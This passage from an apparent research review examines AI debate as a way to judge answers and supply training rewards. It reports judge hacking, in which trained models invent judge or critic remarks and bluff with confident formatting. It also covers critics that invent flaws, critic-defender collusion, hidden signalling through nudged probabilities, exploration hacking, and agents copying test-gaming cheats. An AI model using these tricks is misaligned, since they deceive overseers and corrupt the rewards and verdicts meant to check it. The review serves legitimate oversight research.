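If a judge scores an answer before reading the debate, comparing that score with its final one shows what the debate changed. It's unclear whether scoring first also protects the judge from persuasion. Qian measured the probability that two open models gave their chosen option, first with only the question and then with their own answer in view. It rose from 45.9% to 93.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 77.7% to 98.7% for Inkling, though the models couldn't reason during these measurements, which may have lowered the question-only figures. Still, a judge that has already recorded a wrong score may keep it even when the critic's objection is sound. Kim and Khashabi's models, however, gave up many right answers they had already committed to, so recording a judgment doesn't guarantee that the judge will keep it.

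Making the first judgment final would prevent persuasion altogether, but it would also lose every correction. Li, Liu and Yuen calculated that this would have saved 251 right answers and lost 804 corrections in their 6,525 debates. It would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer were more than 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction. A more selective rule kept the first answer only when the majority changed in the first round. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it saved 74 right answers and lost 56 corrections. All of the saved answers came from a few models that were especially easy to talk out of right answers. For the other models, the rule only lost corrections.

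Another option is to use two copies of the judge. One would record the first score, and the other would read the debate and give its own score without seeing the first. The second copy would have no earlier score of its own to defend or give up. Where the two scores differed, the system could run the code, look up the source or ask a person about the disputed claim. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare CourtEval's judge with one that scores only after the debate, and the version with two copies is also untested.

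## Using debate to supply the training reward

Bias in a judge that scores existing answers distorts the scores without changing the answers, but if the scores are used as training rewards, even a small bias can lead to widespread judge hacking.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a confident phrase that raises their chance of passing from 50% to 90%. In a one-off evaluation, the phrase adds 0.4 percentage points to the average pass rate, which hardly matters. But if each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their pass rate, the phrase will appear in 16% of answers after five rounds and 78% after ten, without making any of them more correct.

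### Training against a judge alone

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. A small Qwen model answered the questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of its own answers that the model passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

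If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that pass and m the share of right answers that fail, the pass rate exceeds accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am.

This gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from a judge that accepts wrong answers, but one that is right 20% of the time can gain up to 80. Judge hacking could therefore be worst on the tasks where a model is least accurate. When Zhou let the models reason in full, accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

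Other judges also accepted the new mistakes. A Gemma model from a different family passed 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after. A panel that passed an answer only if judges from three families all agreed passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it passed to about 1%, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem.

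Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K in 12 combinations with eight judges. The judges passed more solutions after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded the pass rate, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. With the worst judge, the pass rate reached nearly 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The strongest judge did better, but it still passed a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had stopped it from improving. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward.

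### Training models to debate

An opponent might expose these mistakes before they earn a reward, but only if it is good at finding them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether training debaters to win would also make the judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B argued for different answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debate had two rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote their speeches without seeing their opponent's speech for that round.

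At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. Arnesen and colleagues completed the debate from each and used the judge's average final confidence in that side as the speech's reward. If the rewards are r₁ and r₂, training steers the model to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target is to prefer the first speech 80% of the time.

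Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training a consultant with no opponent brought no gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants learned to repeat themselves. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material came from their first. When GPT-4o judged instead, its ranking of the debaters almost matched the training judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the consultants was much less similar (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

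Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% when it read speeches for both sides by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-round debates, which had no rebuttals, worked as well as two-round ones. The benefit of debate seems to come mainly from the judge hearing both sides.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers that the models had to defend, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses debate to train a model to solve problems. The model chooses its own answer and an opponent attacks that answer. The main question is whether the model's answers improve. The judge also sees the whole problem, so the debaters' only advantage is that they become better at mathematics than the judge.

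### Alice, Bob and the judge

The problems resemble those of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. The same model, which is in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles, and training improves it in both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. It solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model starts slightly below that but soon passes it.

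The researchers compared four ways of rewarding Alice:

- **Judge alone:** the judge reads only Alice's solution.
- **Debate without a reply:** the judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique.
- **Debate with a reply:** Alice also answers the critique before the judge decides.
- **True answers:** a program checks Alice's final answer against the correct one. This gives a rough upper limit for the other methods.

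The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If a share r of the votes goes to Alice, her reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25. A reply earns the same reward r as the solution. Critiques and replies have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the penalty for exceeding it grows with the excess. Both roles can first reason privately at any length.

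To work out which turn deserves credit, the system picks one turn at random and keeps everything before it fixed. It generates several versions of that turn, continues the debate to the end from each, and learns from the differences in reward. When the debate has no reply, about half of the training goes into Alice's solutions because the turn is picked at random.

At deployment, the developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

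### Accuracy with and without Bob

The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy and to check the judge's verdicts. For the verdicts, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge passes and fails, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it passes and fails. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

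A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge passes 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. If after training the judge passes 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the pass rate rises from 75% to 94% and the MCC falls to 0.34, although the share of right answers is still 75%.

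With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate without a reply | 74.7% |
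| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This share is imprecise because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, the share would be 57%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

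The plateau is probably more useful than the extra two points. On a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. If the judge alone supplied the reward, they would see it still rising and might continue until the model was much worse.

However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the training of two roles stable, and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in judge hacking may therefore reflect slower training. A run with the judge alone at the same low learning rate would help settle this.

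### What Alice learned

When trained without Bob, Alice learned to write solutions that included made-up remarks from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions had such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Alice also wrote with more authority and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

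In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type some older letters before it arrives. Alice's solution claimed that Bob couldn't find any flaws and ended by repeatedly assuring the judge that 128 was correct. The judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted her answer.

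Tricks like these work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical method solves only some. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from the true answers carried over much less well to new problems, but learning to convince the judge was less affected. A model might therefore learn a general habit of judge hacking from just a few questions where it succeeds.

With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts but no longer showed the same hacking behaviour. In one debate, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression and calculated it at a value the variables could never reach. Bob pointed this out in a short critique, and the judge checked the claim and failed the solution. In another, Bob made up an objection to a correct solution, but the judge reworked the algebra and passed the solution.

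Simpler changes didn't have this effect. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than using the judge alone, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, debate with a critic that didn't train alongside Alice also did no better than the judge alone, so a critic apparently has to keep up with new tricks as they appear.

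### How Bob hacked the judge

The same training taught Bob to exploit the judge. His critiques pointed out real mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. In preliminary runs without a limit on visible length, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge's length bias did more harm in these runs than it would have in an ordinary evaluation, where it would have raised some scores.

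Training produced the same behaviour whether Bob was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions or never to suggest that a solution was correct. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because a critic receives almost no reward when it persuades the judge to pass Alice's answer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, judges were more accurate when the critic was free to agree, but this reward would train the critic not to.

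### The advantage of speaking second

Bob chooses his attack after reading Alice's solution, so Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack he might choose. If she can't reply, she can't even correct a false quotation. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this imbalance by having both debaters write at the same time, but that isn't possible here because Bob needs Alice's solution before he can criticise it.

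The DeepMind researchers discuss the imbalance in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. They would regard the debate as working correctly even if Bob lied, because only Alice's first answer is kept. In their view, Bob's advantage makes the test usefully strict, since Alice can win only with a very convincing solution.

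There is a good argument for this. What Alice can learn depends mainly on how much more often right answers pass than wrong ones, and a harsh critic can increase that difference. These invented figures show how, and also where it stops working:

| | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Harsh critic that often finds real errors | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
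| Critic that wins almost every time | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

The harsh critic in the middle row fails many good answers but still gives Alice a stronger incentive to be right. The critic in the last row is even stricter, but Alice gains almost nothing by being right. The runs without a length limit were probably close to this last case.

One experiment supports the researchers' view that Bob needn't be honest. They explicitly told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, and Bob invented errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

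The length limit stops Bob from winning through sheer volume, but it also restricts honest objections. The researchers acknowledge that an error that takes 300 words to explain may get through. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, so this drawback seems minor on contest problems, where one wrong step is often enough to decide the verdict. It could be much more serious for a long program or a research report, where Bob might have to connect several passages to show that anything is wrong. The limit also doesn't prevent other tricks. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and used more bold type.

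The case for strictness also assumes that the debate is used only for training and then discarded. When a system uses debate to grade essays or compare finished answers, the verdict is the final output, and a bluff that fails a good answer is simply a mistake. A critic trained in this way would probably need further training, or a strong defender, before being used for scoring.

### When Alice can reply

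A reply lets Alice answer the points Bob chose to attack. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable in debates with a reply, less reliable in debates without one, and least reliable with no debate. Alice's accuracy followed the same order.

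When Alice could not reply, Bob easily misled the weakened judge by inventing quotations and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. In one debate with a reply, Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine a piece of calculus that was correct. Alice explained why it was correct, and the judge passed the solution. Many other replies were less sensible and used capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a reply.

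The paper also states that judge hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the policy is the model in training). Wang questions whether that gap is what matters. One comparison measured how soon a judge's false positive rate rose halfway from its initial value to 100%. A judge six times the size of its model reached that point 3.5 times sooner than a better judge that was only five times the size of its model. The judge's accuracy may matter more than its advantage over the model, but Wang had only 12 combinations, too few to separate the two explanations. Only one of them used a judge smaller than the model, so DeepMind's claim about weaker judges remains largely untested.

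### Limits of the critic

To see whether Bob could do better, the DeepMind researchers stopped training Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, which may be one reason debate falls short of training on the true answers.

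The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, with or without Bob. Ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was evidently an easier way for Alice to earn rewards. The researchers note that this is a mild test, because a model that learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct. They also assume that the two roles don't collude at the start.

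All of these results come from problems with a single correct answer. On a task such as judging an essay, Bob would have more to quibble about, and the judge would have less to check his quibbles against. Researchers also couldn't plot true accuracy to see whether training was going wrong. The DeepMind team suggests training smaller models on such tasks and using a stronger AI judge in place of known correct answers. That would detect tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but if both judges prefer long answers or markdown, a model that learned to exploit the preference would appear to be improving.

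## Collusion between critic and defender

Debate training relies on the critic trying to beat the defender. If the critic instead goes along with a false answer, the judge sees a defence that nobody has seriously challenged and may trust the answer more because a critic has supposedly checked it.

Collusion means that the critic and defender act together in a way that misleads the judge. It can be deliberate, as when a critic hides a flaw because it wants the answer to pass. It can also come from habit, as when two copies of one model miss the same flaw or a polite critic accepts a weak defence. The transcript alone doesn't let the judge distinguish these cases, because in each one the critic reports that the answer looks correct. A more capable critic would help only if the original critic missed the flaw, since a critic that hides flaws needs different incentives.

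### What researchers have observed

So far, most of the evidence is of unplanned agreement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes a format in which the debaters nearly copied each other's arguments instead of checking them independently. In Qian's survey experiments, friendly instructions produced far more professed agreement than hostile ones, but the models' own answers changed little.

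DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to testing deliberate collusion. The researchers told both sides to mislead, instructing the critic to help wrong answers pass and right ones fail. At first the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics, but training still taught the defender to solve problems correctly. The collusion did not last, but it came only from the prompt, and a shared goal that two models had learned in earlier training might last longer.

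Spontaneous coordination between models remains a theoretical worry in debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers must show before relying on debate, considers a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment to help the system in training. Giving the debaters opposed rewards wouldn't prevent that. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. They note that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt, unless the hack has already succeeded.

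Two models might also coordinate without saying so openly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one side reports a series of probabilities and small inaccuracies go unpunished. A debater can nudge its reports up or down to reveal a hidden fact without hurting its chance of winning, and the amount it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper studies information that reaches the judge, but the same nudges could presumably carry a signal to the opponent. Nobody appears to have shown this in a debate.

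### When a deal pays

Suppose an answer is wrong and the critic has found the flaw. The judge fails the answer 80% of the time if the critic points out the flaw and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The defender gets a reward of 1 when the answer passes, and the critic gets a reward of 1 when it fails. In the last column, each side also gets a bonus of 1 if they agree, which a designer might add to encourage constructive discussion.

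| Critic's choice | Opposed rewards (defender, critic) | With a bonus for agreement (defender, critic) |
|---|---|---|
| Point out the flaw | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Keep quiet | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 1.1 |

When the rewards are opposed, they always add up to 1. Silence raises the defender's reward by 0.7 and lowers the critic's by the same amount, so no deal can raise both. The bonus makes silence better for both sides, as would any bonus above 0.7. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) sums up the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

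Penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate can have a similar effect. Suppose a critic has a 50% chance of winning. Explaining a subtle flaw would raise that to 55% if the judge can follow the explanation, but there is a 12% risk of confusing the judge so badly that neither side earns anything. The critic's expected reward would fall from 0.50 to 0.88 × 0.55, or about 0.48, so it does better to leave the flaw out. If a confused judge split the reward evenly instead, the critic would gain by explaining the flaw.

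Opposed rewards also fail to prevent collusion if the models care about something the rewards don't cover. In the table, silence makes the false verdict 70 percentage points more likely and lowers the critic's expected reward by 0.7, so a critic would keep quiet if it valued that verdict at more than 1, the reward for winning. Even a simple bias could have this effect. A critic that favours writing from its own model family might be reluctant to fault it.

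The table doesn't apply when models are only prompted. A critic that was never trained with a reward for winning has only its instructions and its existing habits, which may include agreeing with people. Most of the scoring systems that researchers have built, including CourtEval and MADRAG, use critics of this kind. These critics are often too harsh, which suggests that a forceful prompt can overcome the tendency to agree, but it doesn't give the critic an incentive to look for the flaw that matters.

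### A penalty for being wrong together

Strictly opposed rewards teach the critic to attack correct answers. Elasky and colleagues propose a compromise. When the critic and the defender disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither earns anything.

Elasky and colleagues don't give reward amounts, so suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If an objection has probability q of persuading the judge, the critic's expected reward for making it is 2q − 1. Agreeing with a right answer earns 0, so a false objection has a higher expected reward only if it would succeed more than half the time. Under fully opposed rewards, the critic would do better to object whenever it had any chance of success.

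When the critic and defender agree on a wrong answer, the penalty depends on whether an answer key or the judge has to catch the mistake. With an answer key, the penalty for agreeing is always 1, and the critic can't do worse by objecting. Without one, the judge has to notice the error itself. If it does so 10% of the time, the average penalty for agreeing is only 0.1. A critic with a 30% chance of persuading the judge would then average −0.4 by objecting and −0.1 by keeping quiet. With these numbers, it should object only if its chance of persuading the judge is above 45%.

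The rule prevents deals that benefit both sides, because agreement never earns a reward above zero and the rewards from a disagreement add up to zero. But it can still keep a critic from reporting a real flaw that it can't explain well. This is a serious weakness on tasks without known answers, where the judge most needs help.

Elasky and colleagues haven't reported results from training with this rule. The DeepMind team's preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training with the judge alone. This is mildly discouraging, but allowing draws differs from this rule unless both sides also lose for sharing a mistake.

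### Ending the debate early

A stopping rule can encourage agreement even if the scoring doesn't. As described in its text, CourtEval ends the debate when either the critic or the defender reports no further issue. Suppose each does so in 30% of rounds even though a flaw remains. If either can end the debate, 94% of debates will be over by the end of the fourth round. If both must report no issue in the same round, and they do so independently, 31% will be. Copies of one model would probably concede together more often than independent agents would.

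Training could make collusion worse if it penalizes both sides for long debates. Suppose each extra round lowers each side's reward by 0.05, and the critic's next objection would raise its chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Stopping now leaves the critic 0.01 better off and the defender 0.09 better off, so both have an incentive to end the debate early.

The protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse depends even more on the critic. The judge checks a claim only if the critic objects to it, and the defender wins if there is no objection. This works when the critic loses by staying silent, but if the two sides share a goal, the critic doesn't object and the judge checks nothing.

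*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives a rule for stopping a debate without a concession, for questions where the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each side presents its strongest first. The debate stops once the losing side can no longer catch up. For example, suppose the judge is 88% sure of one answer, which is a lead of about 2 in log-odds. If the other side's last argument moved the judge by 0.3 and it has five arguments left, it can gain at most 1.5, so the debate stops. A colluding critic could still abuse this rule by opening with a weak argument, because the rule would then treat all its remaining arguments as weaker.

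### Starting with models that don't collude

The DeepMind researchers accept that debate works only if both models try as hard as they can to win. In their blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they warn that models which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting training before that happens. If the models don't collude at the start, each small step towards collusion should reduce the reward of one of them. In the table above, a critic that keeps quiet about 1% more flaws loses an average of 0.007 reward per wrong answer, and training discourages behaviour that consistently loses even a little reward.

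They conclude that developers who want to use debate to monitor possibly untrustworthy models should first train the models to debate, then run full debates on some of the models' work after deployment. Without that training, two suspect models have no reason to expose each other in a debate.

The argument seems sound, provided the critic actually tries out the better objections during training. The safety case sketch discusses the risk of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reward. A critic that never makes an effective objection can't be reinforced for making one. The sketch calls the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap. Guan and Hou's failed training runs show that models may not learn what the incentives favour, although their models were small and showed no sign of colluding.

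Honest models could also become bad critics. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, no longer encountering lies, forget how to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins. The DeepMind team looked for such cycles by matching critics and defenders from slightly different stages of training. They saw no clear cycles, but they tested only one kind of task and only nearby stages.

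### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that one agent's bad behaviour can easily spread to others without any agreement between them. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned code written to get around a test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

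These results come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat assessed by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

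Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and also learn from the record how to cheat. Both probably contribute, since many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

None of this is collusion against a judge, so the experiments can't show how often a critic would side with a defender it is supposed to beat. They had no critic and defender, no opposed rewards and no training, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The AI reviewer was also rarely fooled, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. After seeing one of these cheats, 59 of 172 agents cheated anyway.

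They are more relevant to what debating models get to read. If a system shows its models earlier debates along with the verdicts, the models could copy a bad argument that the judge accepted. The warning results also raise the possibility that a critic is less effective once an answer has official approval, which would be a reason not to show everyone the judge's first score before the critic speaks. This is a guess based on a different setting, where the warnings were meant to influence other workers, not a judge.

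Exploits have spread similarly among agents outside these tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the remaining 34 problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in another case, the agents that found the shared exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the sharing influenced them.

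### Checks for collusion

The most direct check is to plant errors in answers and count how many the critic reports. The test also needs correct answers, or a critic that objects to everything will pass. If the critic catches all of 60 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is unlikely to be above 5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends a similar audit before deployment, using questions with known answers to test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

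To tell whether a critic missed an error or concealed it, a tester could also give the critic's model the same answers outside the debate and ask whether they are right. If the model finds 90% of the errors alone but only 60% as a critic, it is evidently withholding errors it can find. This comparison still needs to be tried in a real scoring system, and a model that recognised the test could behave well only during the test.

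Using different model families removes the most obvious source of shared habits, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it barely reduced the share of false claims that two models both accept. Vaid found that models can differ enormously in how readily they copy a cheat. Which model resists best may depend on the task, since Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another 2026 study that Vaid cites.

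Swapping roles can reveal whether one model is an unusually lenient critic, if the two sides run on different models. Swapping the speaking order tests whether the judge's estimate depends on who speaks first. In the simplified debates of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, if reversing the order moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case error is at least 0.2. But two colluding models could produce the same false verdict in either order, so a stable result doesn't rule out collusion.

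Human audits depend less on the models than the other checks do. They should include plenty of answers that the critic and defender both endorsed, because nothing in those debates would alert the judge to a mistake. If 2% of such answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one wrong answer 87% of the time, though the auditor still has to recognise it. Finding the mistake may not undo its influence. In Vaid's experiment, most agents still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Deleting the example from the shared record might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

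## Debate compared with cheaper ways to reduce bias

A debate already costs several times as much as a single judge, and planted errors, swapped roles and human audits add to that. The same money could pay for simpler remedies, some of which have improved AI judges about as much as debate has, though on different tests.

### What a debate costs

AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word), usually more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. According to Kumar and colleagues, scoring one quality of one summary with CourtEval uses an average of 19,287 input tokens and 2,712 output tokens. They put the price at $0.0377, based on GPT-4o rates of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. But the main text of their paper gives rates twice as high, which would raise the price to about $0.075. Scoring all 1,600 SummEval summaries on four qualities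 would cost about $240 at the lower rates and $480 at the higher ones.

CourtEval is also slow. Four rounds take about 12 times as long as a single judgment. Running the roles in parallel wouldn't help much, because each model has to read what the previous one wrote.

For D3, Harrasse and colleagues report 850 tokens for a single judge, 3,050 for parallel defences (MORE) and 4,650 for a repeated exchange (SAMRE). MORE thus uses about 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge and SAMRE about 5.5 times as many, although the paper's text gives 4.65 for SAMRE. SAMRE used 1,600 more tokens than MORE and was 1.2 points more accurate. Its stopping rule ended 58% of debates by the second round and saved 40% of the tokens that five fixed rounds would have used.

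The paper's dollar figures can't be right. It gives the cost of a single judgment as $0.09, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Even if all 850 of the judgment's tokens were output, they would cost less than $0.026. The token counts may also be too low. Each of D3's five jurors reads the question, both answers and the debate, so the jury alone should need more than 3,050 tokens. The paper may count shared text only once, in which case the real ratios are higher.

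### Both orders, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

Judging a pair in both orders is the standard remedy for position bias. Suppose one answer is really d points better and the first slot adds b points. The judge's scores differ by d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so the average is d. When the judge only picks a winner, the verdict usually stands if both orders agree and otherwise becomes a tie. Judging in both orders has no effect on a bias that follows the answer itself, such as a preference for markdown.

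A rubric lists what the judge should assess, which makes irrelevant features less likely to affect the verdict. Step-by-step reasoning makes the judge analyse the answers before choosing one, so the verdict can depend on the analysis instead of a first impression.

Soumik compared nine strategies, including an unmodified short prompt, on five judges. None of them was a debate. These are the rates of agreement with people for five of the strategies, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench:

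| Judge | Short prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Combining all three takes two calls to the judge. The combination improved three of the judges by 4.5 to 11.5 points and made no clear difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the same strategy and cost about $0.015 per comparison. Flash's and Claude's gains from the combination remain significant after correcting for the 20 statistical comparisons Soumik made. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning alone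 is significant in one statistical test but not in another.

Part of the improvement may come from judges declaring more ties. People called 24% of these pairs ties, while Flash called only 4% ties with the short prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Claude, however, declared fewer ties with the combined strategy and still agreed with people more often.

Extra ties lower accuracy when every pair has a clear winner. Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. On these pairs, judging both orders lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

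Higher agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. With the combined strategy, four of the five judges leaned further towards padded answers. GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell, from +0.40 to +0.32, but Pro also got worse at choosing the longer answer when it was better. In 25 pairs where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, it chose the complete answer 25 times with the short prompt and 22 times with the combined strategy. Step-by-step reasoning was more useful against style bias, reducing Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49.

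### Repeated scores and a one-line criterion

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer judges on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each question has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and was right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others, so a tie for first counted as wrong. The two most useful techniques were averaging eight scores and adding one sentence about what matters for the type of question, such as whether the mathematical steps are valid. Costs in the table are relative to one GPT-5.4 score per answer.

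| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores with criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the company charges for the input once. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores. Switching models was the cheapest way to improve, since Haiku beat GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the cost. The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points comes from comparing Haiku with a single score from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4 alone, the gain from both techniques was 11.9 points.

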